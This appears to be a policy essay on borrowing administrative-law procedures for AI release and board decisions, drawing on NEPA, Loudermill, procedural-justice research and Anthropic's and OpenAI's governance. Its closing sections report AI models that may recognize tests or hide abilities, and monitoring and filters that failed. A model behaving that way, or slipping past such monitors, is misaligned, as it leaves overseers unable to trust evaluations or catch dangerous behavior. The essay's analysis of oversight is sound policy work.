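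NEPA requires agencies to examine a project's environmental effects before deciding, but an agency can find that a project will do serious damage and still approve it. Since 2023, the environmental impact statement must also examine any environmental harm from not going ahead. An AI company's release assessment could likewise examine the harm from wrongly holding back a release, so that the case for delay gets the same scrutiny as the case for release.

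More than 100,000 federal actions a year fall under NEPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). Historically, at least 95 percent have belonged to categories that agencies exempt because such actions rarely do significant harm. About 4 percent get a shorter assessment, and 1 percent or less need a full impact statement. Opponents have challenged fewer than 1 percent of all these actions in court.

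Full statements can still be very long. A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal board that licenses railways held six public meetings, received more than 1,900 comments and published over 3,600 pages, about 600 of which were the statement itself. It approved the line in December 2021. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the board had not fully analyzed the extra drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast that the railway would make possible.

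In May 2025, all eight justices who took part voted to reverse the appeals court in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Construction of the railway had still not begun. Five of the justices went well beyond this case and told judges to accept an agency's choices about the scope and detail of a study if they fall within what the Supreme Court (2025) called "a broad zone of reasonableness". Agencies need not study the effects of separate projects, even if those effects are foreseeable. A flawed study no longer necessarily cancels an approval. The challenger needs some reason to think the agency might have decided differently with a better study.

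The other three justices reached the same result on a narrower ground. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the board had no legal power to reject a railway over harms that oil companies would cause with its cargo, so studying those harms could not have affected its decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025) quotes both opinions at length and expects the ruling to reduce the law's burdens at least somewhat. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* (2025) prefers Sotomayor's reasoning and predicts that the majority's reasoning will add to the confusion. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, objects that the majority barely explained why it left the required level of detail to the agency's judgment instead of treating it as a question of law for the courts. Environmental plaintiffs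 have lost all eighteen NEPA cases that the Supreme Court has decided, according to *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*.

Sotomayor's test is the better one for AI companies to copy, because most of the harm from a released model would come from what other people do with it. A company that adopted the majority's limit could treat a cyberattack carried out with its model as someone else's project and leave it out of the assessment. Under Sotomayor's test, the company would have to study the attack, because it is free to withhold the model for that reason.

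### What company directors owe

Courts defer far more to company directors than to agencies. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a challenger rebuts this presumption, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise. The rule protects directors who take sensible risks that turn out badly, and it keeps judges from second-guessing business decisions in hindsight.

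The most famous case in which directors lost this protection is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, negotiated its sale to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, about 48 percent above the market price. He called a board meeting for the next day without telling most directors its purpose. At the meeting, he spoke for about 20 minutes and did not mention that he had suggested the price himself. The directors had no valuation study and had not read the merger agreement. The chief financial officer told them that $55 was at the low end of the fair range. Pritzker wanted an answer within a day, and the board approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening.

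The court found, by three votes to two, that the directors were grossly negligent because they had failed to inform themselves. It did not find that $55 was too low or that anyone had acted dishonestly. The large premium over the market price did not excuse the directors, because the market price might not have reflected the value of the whole company. One dissenting judge answered that they were experienced businesspeople who knew the company well and could recognize a good offer quickly. The case settled for $23.5 million, most of which Pritzker's side paid.

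A year later, Delaware let companies protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies have since done so. Boards also began to buy more outside opinions on whether a price is fair. Some of these opinions contain real analysis, but a board can buy one mainly to have it on file.

Under *Van Gorkom*, directors must inform themselves before they decide. OpenAI's old board seems to have done quite well by this standard. Its inquiry had gaps, but the directors had spent weeks on their decision and knew far more about it than Trans Union's directors knew about theirs. The duty does not require a board to hear the chief executive, warn investors or explain itself to staff, so directors can satisfy the law and still have the company reject their decision within a weekend.

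The case applies even more narrowly to model releases, because it covers decisions that directors make themselves. If a chief executive approves a release and the directors only hear about it, they have a looser duty to monitor.

### Should private companies follow rules written for agencies?

The legal case against borrowing the *Chenery* rule is strong, because the rule depends on the fact that an agency uses power Congress has lent it. The justices would not supply a better reason for the SEC because Congress had given the choice to the SEC, not to judges. They also needed to know the agency's reasons in order to review them. Courts are more lenient with other decision-makers. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds Congress never stated, and that appeals courts can affirm a judgment that a lower court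 reached for the wrong reason. Delaware courts will likewise usually uphold a board's decision if they can attribute it to any rational business purpose.

An AI company also has no equivalent of the court that reviews an agency's decision and can make it start again. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can ordinarily cancel a release because the written reasons were inadequate, although new AI laws add some outside checks. Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance. Without a court to review its reasons, a company could fill its written statement with public relations.

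Even agencies don't have to give notice and take public comment on many of the decisions that matter most here. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters of "agency management or personnel", general statements of policy, and rules about an agency's own organization. The act would not require an agency to notify the public before dismissing its own chief. Much of a frontier safety framework might also count as a general statement of policy. A company that opened such decisions to public comment would be doing more than Congress requires of agencies.

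These procedures can cause long delays. The passive-restraint rule went through about 60 rulemaking notices before it reached the Supreme Court, and the railway's opponents delayed the project for more than three years after its approval. An AI company that took that long to decide on a release would be assessing an obsolete model. Public notice could also reveal a security weakness before the company had fixed it.

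The argument for borrowing agency procedures starts with the people who bear the risk. Notice and comment gives a say to people who must live with a rule but cannot vote on it. Hospitals and banks are in much the same position when a company releases a model that can find unknown security flaws, whether or not they are its customers. Congress never delegated the power to release such a model, so no legislature has limited that power or can take it back without passing a new law. That seems a poor reason to expect less explanation from the company than from an agency.

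Directors can also use *State Farm*, *Chenery* and *Fox*. Like the judges in those cases, they usually know less than the staff whose work they are reviewing. They would probably do badly at deciding whether a model can help somebody build a weapon. They are much better placed to check whether the report deals with the evidence against its own conclusion, whether it skips an obvious alternative such as release to a small group of vetted users, and whether it admits that the company is departing from its earlier policy. If the report falls short, they can send the decision back without making it themselves. *Seven County* supplies a sensible limit, since directors need not hold up a release over a gap in the paperwork that could not have changed the result.

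This would take far less work than full rulemaking, because the company would not have to publish every draft or answer thousands of letters. OpenAI could adopt it fairly easily, since its board can already reverse the chief executive's decision. Anthropic would have to change more, because its directors ordinarily receive the Risk Report only after two executives have approved it. At either company, the review would have to come before the release. A court can cancel a permit before work starts on the site, but directors can do very little about flawed reasoning if they discover it a week after a model's weights are public.

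The main weakness of having a board apply these doctrines is that directors are less independent than judges. Federal judges have life tenure and owe nothing to the agencies they review, while directors may owe their seats to the chief executive and often own shares that would lose value if there were a delay. Such directors could apply all three doctrines and still approve everything. They would probably catch careless reasoning, the main issue in the seatbelt case, but would be much less likely to stop a chief executive who was determined to go ahead and had competent people to write the reasons.

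## Does giving notice and hearing those affected help?

Notice means telling affected people or overseers about a proposed decision early enough for them to respond, and a hearing is their chance to respond. People defend both on two grounds, which need separate evidence. First, outsiders may know things that the decision-makers don't, so listening to them should improve the decision. Second, people may accept a decision more readily if they had a say in it, even when they dislike the result.

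### Whose comments change a rule?

US agencies publish most rules twice, first as a proposal and then in final form after public comment, so researchers can check whether the text moved toward what commenters wanted. Susan Webb Yackee did this for forty federal rules in *Sweet-Talking the Fourth Branch* (2006) and found that comments from interest groups often changed the final rule. Marissa Golden studied eleven rules in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) and found that agencies seldom changed the core of a proposal. Both findings can be true if agencies readily adjust thresholds, deadlines and exemptions but rarely abandon a plan.

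Agencies do not respond equally to everyone who comments. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analyzed more than thirty rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Businesses submitted more than half of the comments, and public interest groups submitted about 6 percent. Agencies shifted their rules toward what businesses asked for, and more so when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. They found no similar shift toward what other commenters asked for.

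Much of the influence on a decision comes before the formal notice. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, examined ninety Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. Industry sent 81 percent of the comments and public interest groups sent 4 percent. The gap was far wider before the EPA published its proposals, when industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. Ordinary citizens could read a draft only after the agency had discussed it at length with the companies it would regulate.

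Newer studies had similar findings. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules that went through White House review. Rules were more likely to change during review when groups lobbied, especially when only businesses did. Lobbying by public interest groups alone had no such effect. Sending more letters doesn't seem to make up the difference. *Lost in the Flood?*, by Balla and colleagues, found that the EPA was less responsive to mass letter campaigns than to other, more technical comments.

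These studies show fairly convincingly that comments can change decisions, but not that the changes make the decisions better. An agency might relax a deadline because a company gave it useful information about why the deadline was impossible, or because the company hinted at a lawsuit, and the final rule may look the same in both cases. Some of the changes might also have happened without any comments, since a badly drafted proposal attracts complaints but may get fixed anyway.

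An AI company that invited general comments on its next release would probably hear most from large customers, who want the model soon, and from organized campaigns, which it would find easy to discount. It would do better to put specific questions to people who know the answers. For example, it could ask a hospital's security chief how long the hospital takes to fix a software flaw, and ask its own evaluators which tests they had to cut short.

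### Do people accept decisions they had a say in?

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began the modern research on this question with the experiments in *Procedural Justice* (1975). In one of them, students played a business game and were then accused of stealing a rival team's ideas. Some had a hearing in which each side presented its own case, while for others an investigator working for the judge controlled the evidence. Students generally thought the first kind of hearing was fairer, whether they won or lost. Thibaut and Walker argued that people want control over the evidence because they expect it to bring a fairer result.

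Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested that explanation in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. Undergraduates drew up class schedules, and an experimenter set a goal for how many they should complete. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter settled the goal, some only afterward, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterward, when their opinion could no longer affect the goal, still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. Influence therefore explains only part of the benefit. People also seem to value being heard for its own sake, perhaps because it signals respect.

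Field studies find similar patterns when more is at stake. Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that their views of the police and courts depended more on whether they felt fairly treated than on whether they got the result they wanted. For *The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant* (2000), Lind, Greenberg and colleagues interviewed 996 people who had recently lost their jobs. About 1 percent of those who felt very fairly treated filed a wrongful dismissal claim, compared with 17 percent of those who felt very unfairly treated. Surveys like these are weak evidence about cause and effect. For example, workers dismissed without a good reason probably felt badly treated and also had stronger claims.

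In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) challenge the practical importance of fair procedures. They ran many experiments, some with imaginary decisions and some with real ones, and reproduced the earlier finding that a fairer procedure makes people more willing to accept a decision. But they found that whether people liked the outcome mattered far more, and concluded that governments can gain little acceptance through the procedures available to them.

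For a hearing to increase acceptance in this way, it first has to make people think the process was fair, and that belief then has to make them accept the result. As an invented example, suppose a hearing raises perceived fairness by one point on a ten-point scale, and each point of fairness adds a third of a point of acceptance. The hearing then raises acceptance by only a third of a point. Much of the older research stopped at the first step, so its impressive results are often for perceived fairness rather than acceptance.

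Procedure may still matter most to the people a company most needs to persuade. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 samples in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* and found that fair procedures affected people's reactions more when the outcome was bad for them, and very little when they got what they wanted. This is compatible with Esaiasson and colleagues, because a hearing can matter more to losers than to winners and still leave most losers unhappy. OpenAI's employees stood to lose a lot of money when the board dismissed Sam Altman, and on this evidence a hearing would have softened their reaction but come nowhere near reversing it.

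### When a hearing makes a bad decision easier to accept

The students felt better after speaking even when it was too late to change anything, which should worry anyone who designs these procedures. A chief executive who has already promised a launch date could hold a long meeting with worried staff, thank them and release the model on schedule. If the staff leave the meeting calmer, the company will find it easier to go ahead with a release that may have been wrongly approved.

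*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword, since being heard can lead people to accept a bad decision. This problem is more serious at an AI company than in most workplaces because the staff's refusal to go along is one of the few checks on management. Engineers who think a release is reckless can object, resign or go to a regulator. A hearing that persuades them to stay quiet without giving them better evidence removes that check.

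Giving people a say doesn't always make them more willing to accept a decision. In *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity* (1979), Folger and colleagues found that having a say could backfire when people learned that others also thought the outcome unfair. Employees at AI companies constantly share their opinions with each other, so a company that holds hearings that can't change its decisions would probably get through a few launches without protest, but its employees would then distrust the next consultation more than they would have distrusted having none.

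Hearing from staff before managers commit to a decision gives some protection, because managers can still change course easily and employees can check whether they ever do. If a company has consulted staff about twenty releases and altered none of them, the staff would be right to question the purpose of the meetings. All twenty may have been sound, but then the company should be able to name at least a few smaller changes it made, such as adding a test or excluding a group of users from the initial release.

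### A short hearing before dismissal, a full one after

Hearings take time, and the US Supreme Court found a sensible way to limit them in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). James Loudermill, a school security guard, had written on his job application that he had no felony convictions. About eleven months later, his employer discovered a 1968 conviction for grand larceny and fired him for dishonesty without hearing his side. He later said he had thought the offense was a misdemeanor. The court also decided the case of Richard Donnelly, a school bus mechanic who was fired after failing an eye test. A review commission eventually reinstated Donnelly, but without back pay.

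The justices ruled that public employees whom the law protects from dismissal without cause must get a hearing before they lose their jobs. The hearing can be brief, but the employer has to tell the employee about the charges, explain the evidence and listen to the reply. It only has to establish whether there are reasonable grounds for the charges, because a fuller hearing follows the dismissal. The justices reasoned that the later hearing was not enough by itself, because dismissal may not be the right response even when the facts are clear, and an employer is much more open to that argument before acting than after.

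AI executives have no such right against a private company, but a short hearing before the decision and a full review afterward would suit decisions that are hard to reverse. The short hearing catches mistakes that one conversation can reveal, such as a misread document or an innocent explanation. Calling witnesses and weighing disputed evidence can wait for the full review, but not for very long. Loudermill's full review took about nine months, which the court allowed, and by then an AI company would have a new chief executive and probably several new models.

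The same approach could work for a model release. The people who ran the safety tests would get an hour with the decision-maker before the launch, and a full hearing would follow. But the later hearing protects people only if it can still undo the decision, so a company that plans to publish a model's weights has to hold the full hearing first.

### When a warning would defeat the decision

OpenAI's directors believed that Altman would stop the vote if he heard about it. *Loudermill* offers a partial solution. The justices noted that an employer who sees a serious danger in keeping someone at work can suspend the person with pay and hold the hearing during the suspension. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the Court went further, allowing a state university to suspend a police officer without pay or a prior hearing after other police had arrested and charged him. The charges provided some independent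 assurance that the suspension was not arbitrary. The officer was still entitled to a prompt hearing after he was suspended.

Federal courts face the same difficulty when someone might destroy evidence or move money if warned. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without telling the other side. The applicant must swear to facts showing that serious, irreparable harm would come before the other side could be heard, and the applicant's lawyer must explain in writing why notice should not be required. The judge must state in the order why it was issued without notice, and the order normally expires within fourteen days.

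A board could copy most of this. Directors who wanted to act in secret would have to write down why a warning would defeat the decision, and someone with no stake in the outcome, such as a retired judge, would have to agree. The board would then suspend the chief executive on full pay, hand over the charges the same day and hold a hearing soon after. The suspension would lapse unless the board confirmed the dismissal by a fixed date.

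Fourteen days is too long for this purpose, because Altman was back in five. Two or three days would be more realistic, but the directors would need their evidence in order before they started. That would be a burden, but it would also push them to finish the kind of inquiry that OpenAI's board left incomplete. The outside person matters because any board that wants to avoid an awkward conversation can convince itself that a warning would be dangerous.

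None of this justifies secrecy about releases or changes to a safety policy. A model cannot lobby the directors, and employees who learn of a planned release a month early can argue against it but usually cannot prevent it. A company may have narrower legitimate reasons to limit notice of a release, such as an unfixed security flaw or commercial secrets, and it can address those by leaving out details or telling fewer people.

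### Who should an AI company tell, and how early?

The company should first tell the staff who worked on the tests and safeguards, while it can still add a test or change the launch date. The study of air pollution rules suggests that a formal comment period at the end is a poor substitute for involvement in the first draft. Telling the whole company may help staff accept a decision, but it raises the risk of a leak and brings in less information per person, so it makes more sense for policy changes than for unreleased products.

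Regulators can have knowledge that no company has, including intelligence about who is trying to misuse these systems. The law gives them some notice, though not always before a launch. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the act's test for systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they deploy it, so a company can comply without giving outsiders any time to respond before the launch.

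Hospitals, banks and others who would have to defend themselves against a dangerous model usually need time to prepare more than they need a chance to comment. If a model can find unknown flaws in their software, the most useful notice is early access to the model or to a list of the flaws it found. The general public should get notice of changes to safety policies, which rarely involve secrets. Judging from the EPA's experience, public notice of individual releases would bring many letters and little new information, though outside experts might spot something the company had missed.

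### What Anthropic's trustees hear in advance

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a formal right to notice, so it is a useful test of how much such a right helps. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the trustees' special shares came with "protective provisions" requiring notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, specifies that the notice comes in advance.

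*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), describes the corporate charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026. The charter required advance notice to the Trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. According to *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, an earlier version gave the trustees five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes. The post suggested that 2 percent might be a better trigger than 50, but expressed uncertainty about the drawbacks. A 50 percent trigger does seem high, since a buyer could gain a great deal of influence before reaching it. Loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again before its shares began trading, and trading began in November 2026.

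A transfer presumably means handing the model itself to someone else, so an ordinary launch, in which customers use a model on Anthropic's servers, would not trigger this right. Notice of launches has come through the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the current version ordinarily provides for it only after two executives have approved the Risk Report. The charter protects the trustees' notice of a sale better than the RSP protects their notice of a release, even though a release is the more frequent danger.

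The trustees also need enough information to understand what they have heard. Morley and colleagues describe a right to request anything reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. These exceptions are reasonable in principle, but a dispute over whether one applies could easily last longer than five days.

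Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes narrower powers. The trustees' shares let them elect and remove most of the directors, but not vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. According to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026), the trustees also advise management on major decisions, especially about AI's risks. Their advice can be influential, particularly because they choose most of the board, but their surest way to stop a decision is through the directors.

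A vacancy weakened that route in October 2026. The Trust was entitled to fill four of the seven board seats, but one of the four had been empty since May. Anthropic's chief executive, its president and an investor's representative held the other three seats. If the Trust's three directors had voted against these three, loops notes, the chief executive would have had the deciding vote. The trustees could have had full notice of a bad decision and still lost the vote because they had not filled a seat.

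Replacing directors can also be slow. When the trustees choose a "designated" director, or remove one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president sits on that committee. Organizing a vote of thousands of people within five days would be difficult, though there may be good reasons to give employees a say.

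Even a board firmly on the trustees' side might not get to decide whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general is more explicit, and lets the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker adds that Paul Christiano, a director of the foundation that controls OpenAI, also attends the commercial company's board as a non-voting observer. An observer can hear about a plan while the directors are still discussing it, usually before any formal notice would arrive.

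A notice period should last at least as long as the slowest step its recipients might need to take. OpenAI's committee might need a few days to read the safety report and meet. Anthropic's trustees might need several weeks to replace a director, and few companies would delay every launch that long. Anthropic could instead let the trustees pause a release for a short fixed period while the full board considers it. That would give the trustees time to act on the notice they receive, but not a permanent veto.

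## Does having to state reasons improve a decision?

A duty to give written reasons makes it harder for decision-makers to hold a hearing and then ignore what they heard, because readers can see which evidence they used. It may also improve the decision. Writing an argument down can expose a missing step that people overlooked in a meeting, and an author who expects critics has a motive to find the weak premises first. Stated reasons also help staff question later decisions. If a company delays one model because its tests could not detect a certain danger, staff can ask why the next model should go ahead on the same tests.

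But people often decide first and look for reasons afterward, and a fluent writer can defend almost anything. Having to state reasons can even make a decision worse by steering people toward whatever is easiest to explain. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams correlated fairly well with the experts' (0.55), but those of students who first analyzed their reasons hardly did (0.11). The effect is probably smaller in a release decision, since safety evidence is easier to put into words than flavor. Even so, a requirement to state reasons could lead managers to dismiss an experienced tester's unease about a model because the tester cannot yet explain it.

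### An unpredictable reader, before anyone has decided

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that expecting to justify a judgment sometimes reduces bias, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes the bias worse. They concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reached a judgment than what it was.

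Tetlock showed in a 1983 experiment that it matters when people learn they will have to give reasons. Participants read the evidence in a criminal case, in varying order, and normally gave too much weight to whatever came first. This effect disappeared among those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but persisted among those who found out only afterward.

People who know what their audience thinks tend to move toward that view instead of thinking the question through, and people who have already committed to a position mostly come up with more arguments for it. Accountability also does little to correct errors that come from a lack of training. For example, having to write a memo will not teach a manager how often a safety test misses a problem.

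Having to explain a decision can make people use evidence badly. In 1989, Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict students' grades and gave some of them irrelevant details along with the useful information. The irrelevant details had more influence on people who expected to justify their predictions, perhaps because ignoring information is awkward to defend. A very long safety report may therefore reflect its writers' anxiety about criticism, and it can bury the two or three results that should decide the matter.

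Conditions at most AI companies are nearly the opposite of those in which having to state reasons improves a decision. The chief executive usually knows what investors and senior staff want to hear about a release, and often has a launch date in mind before anyone drafts the reasons. An outside reviewer with a record of disagreeing with the company would be a better audience, provided the chief executive knew from the start that this person would read the explanation.

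### Should people answer for the process or the result?

In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that asking people to justify their procedure tended to improve their judgments, while telling them that only the results would count tended to make their judgments more erratic. In a 1992 study by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, students had to decide how much more money to put into a struggling product. Those who expected their decision process to be evaluated were less inclined to keep backing their earlier choice.

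A much longer experiment complicates this. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. All three groups that had to answer for something did better than the group that didn't. Forecasters who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for process shared their knowledge more usefully, which made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasters who answered for both got some of each benefit.

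The difference probably comes from feedback. Forecasters in a long tournament repeatedly find out whether they were right, so they can drop methods that don't work. An AI company gets little such feedback about catastrophes. If it releases ten models and none causes a disaster, the reason may be excellent safety reasoning or luck. Rewarding executives for the absence of disasters would mostly reward luck, so they should be accountable mainly for how they make decisions.

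Some parts of a release decision do get quick feedback, though. Staff can predict how many ways to bypass a model's safeguards outsiders will report in the first month, or how the model will score on a test that an outside evaluator has yet to run. If the written justification includes such predictions, directors can hold people to both standards.

### Experienced judges leave out what influenced them

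Judges, unlike students and volunteer forecasters, give reasons as part of their job. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international criminal tribunal. They varied the defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics and which side a weak precedent favored. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the defendant's characteristics had a large one. Yet the judges did not mention those characteristics in their written reasons.

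Every judge in the experiment wrote reasons, so it cannot show whether they would have been more biased if they hadn't had to. But it does show that a well-written explanation can reveal nothing about what really influenced the decision. Spamann and Klöhn could detect the influence only because they compared many decisions on nearly identical cases. A board could do a rough version of this by comparing the explanations for several releases. If the company dismissed a failed test as unreliable for a model it was eager to sell, but relied on the same test when it delayed a less valuable one, the directors would have good reason to ask why.

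### Reasons that the losing side could accept

In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a standard for private health insurers called "accountability for reasonableness". American insurers were refusing to pay for some treatments, and patients had little reason to trust companies that might profit from a refusal. Daniels and Sabin doubted that people would ever agree on which treatments deserved the money, so they asked what sort of process a patient could reasonably accept even after being denied coverage.

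Daniels and Sabin's "accountability for reasonableness" sets four conditions for how health insurers decide which treatments to cover. The insurer must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. Fair-minded people must be able to accept those reasons as relevant to meeting members' needs with limited money. Patients must have a way to challenge a decision, and the insurer must be willing to revise it when new evidence or arguments appear. A regulator or the industry must ensure that insurers meet the other three conditions. Daniels and Sabin expected the published reasons to build up like case law, so that an insurer that had paid for one patient's treatment would have to pay for the next patient's or explain the difference.

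An AI company can meet the first condition fairly easily, except where it has real secrets to keep. The second rules out some reasons that probably matter a great deal in private. An insurer can tell a patient that the money it saved will pay for other members' treatment, but a hospital that suffers a cyberattack gets no share of an AI company's revenue, so it couldn't be expected to accept "we needed the sales" as a reason. It might well accept the reason that the model helps defenders find flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. This condition is weak because someone has to decide who counts as fair-minded, and a company that picks its own panel will tend to choose agreeable people.

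Appeals are much harder to arrange. A patient who is refused treatment knows about the refusal and can often still get the treatment. People who will be harmed by a released model don't know it yet, and by the time they find out, an appeal can't undo the release. Somebody else has to challenge the decision for them beforehand. Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), including anonymously, but a reckless decision might not breach the policy. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are better placed because they can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, though they had not done so by the time the August 2026 report appeared.

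Enforcement is also weak. Anthropic commits to hiring an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed the RSP's main procedures, but this review does not cover whether its decisions were sound. The firm could confirm that Anthropic published its reasons on time without assessing the reasons themselves.

### What Anthropic wrote in August 2026

Anthropic's Risk Reports are a good test of how much stating reasons achieves in practice. In early 2026, Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that no other frontier AI company gave structured explanations of its decisions to proceed. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes the company's models as of July 15, including the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low".

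Readers can learn something about what would have changed Anthropic's conclusions. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), describes a test of whether models can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, and Anthropic thinks a score of about 85 percent would represent a model that could fully replace its research staff, so readers know what score to watch for. But Anthropic might still release a model that crossed the automated-research threshold. The RSP commits the company to delay such a model only in certain situations, for example when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained.

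The rating for misalignment is much harder to define. Anthropic attributed the increase to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but added that its own arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Becoming less confident after a run of bad surprises is sensible. But thezvi complains that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", so nobody outside can say how many more incidents would raise the rating again. Thezvi also noticed that Anthropic rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low". If that is one part of the total, the total can hardly be "very low". This may only be loose wording, but written reasons are supposed to let readers find such problems.

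Anthropic lists four main limitations of its misalignment analysis, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. It also had its Mythos 5 model check the draft safety case against internal messages, documents and code, and published the criticisms. The model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that senior people had disagreed about raising the risk level. It is odd to have a model review its own maker's safety case, but both points are useful for the public to know. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

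Raising an objection is easier than answering it. thezvi welcomed Anthropic's report overall, but found that the company several times conceded a version of his objections and left its conclusions unchanged. For instance, Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to catch dangerous behavior, but it had failed to notice 141,006 cases in which models under evaluation had unintended internet access. A company can reasonably keep its conclusion after conceding a problem if the problem is small, but it should explain why the problem is small.

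The report also shows how much a written argument can miss. For eleven months, until April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on models. When Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, the filters were still off, and it had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. Writing the argument down did not reveal the omission, but it made the correction easier, because in August Anthropic could identify what the analysis had left out and change its February rating from "very low" to "low".

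A company can also avoid being held to its earlier reasons by changing the standard. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may meet the first description but not the second. The narrower wording may be a better measure of the danger, but a reader who compared only the two verdicts would not see that the standard had changed.

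### What the public cannot read

Anthropic allows itself to redact material for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, and to keep dangerous information from spreading. It promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and aims to briefly justify each one. At least 200 employees receive the full text. In February, the contents list of Anthropic's first Risk Report included an appendix titled only "redacted". In August, the company removed all details of an incident that Mythos 5 rated among the most informative about whether its models were aligned. The model argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account. Readers can't judge whether that is true without the full text, so they need a reviewer who has seen it.

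METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what such a reviewer can add. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. That matters because the RSP leaves this judgment to Anthropic, and if the company decides no model has crossed the threshold, it must get an outside review only when the trustees request one.

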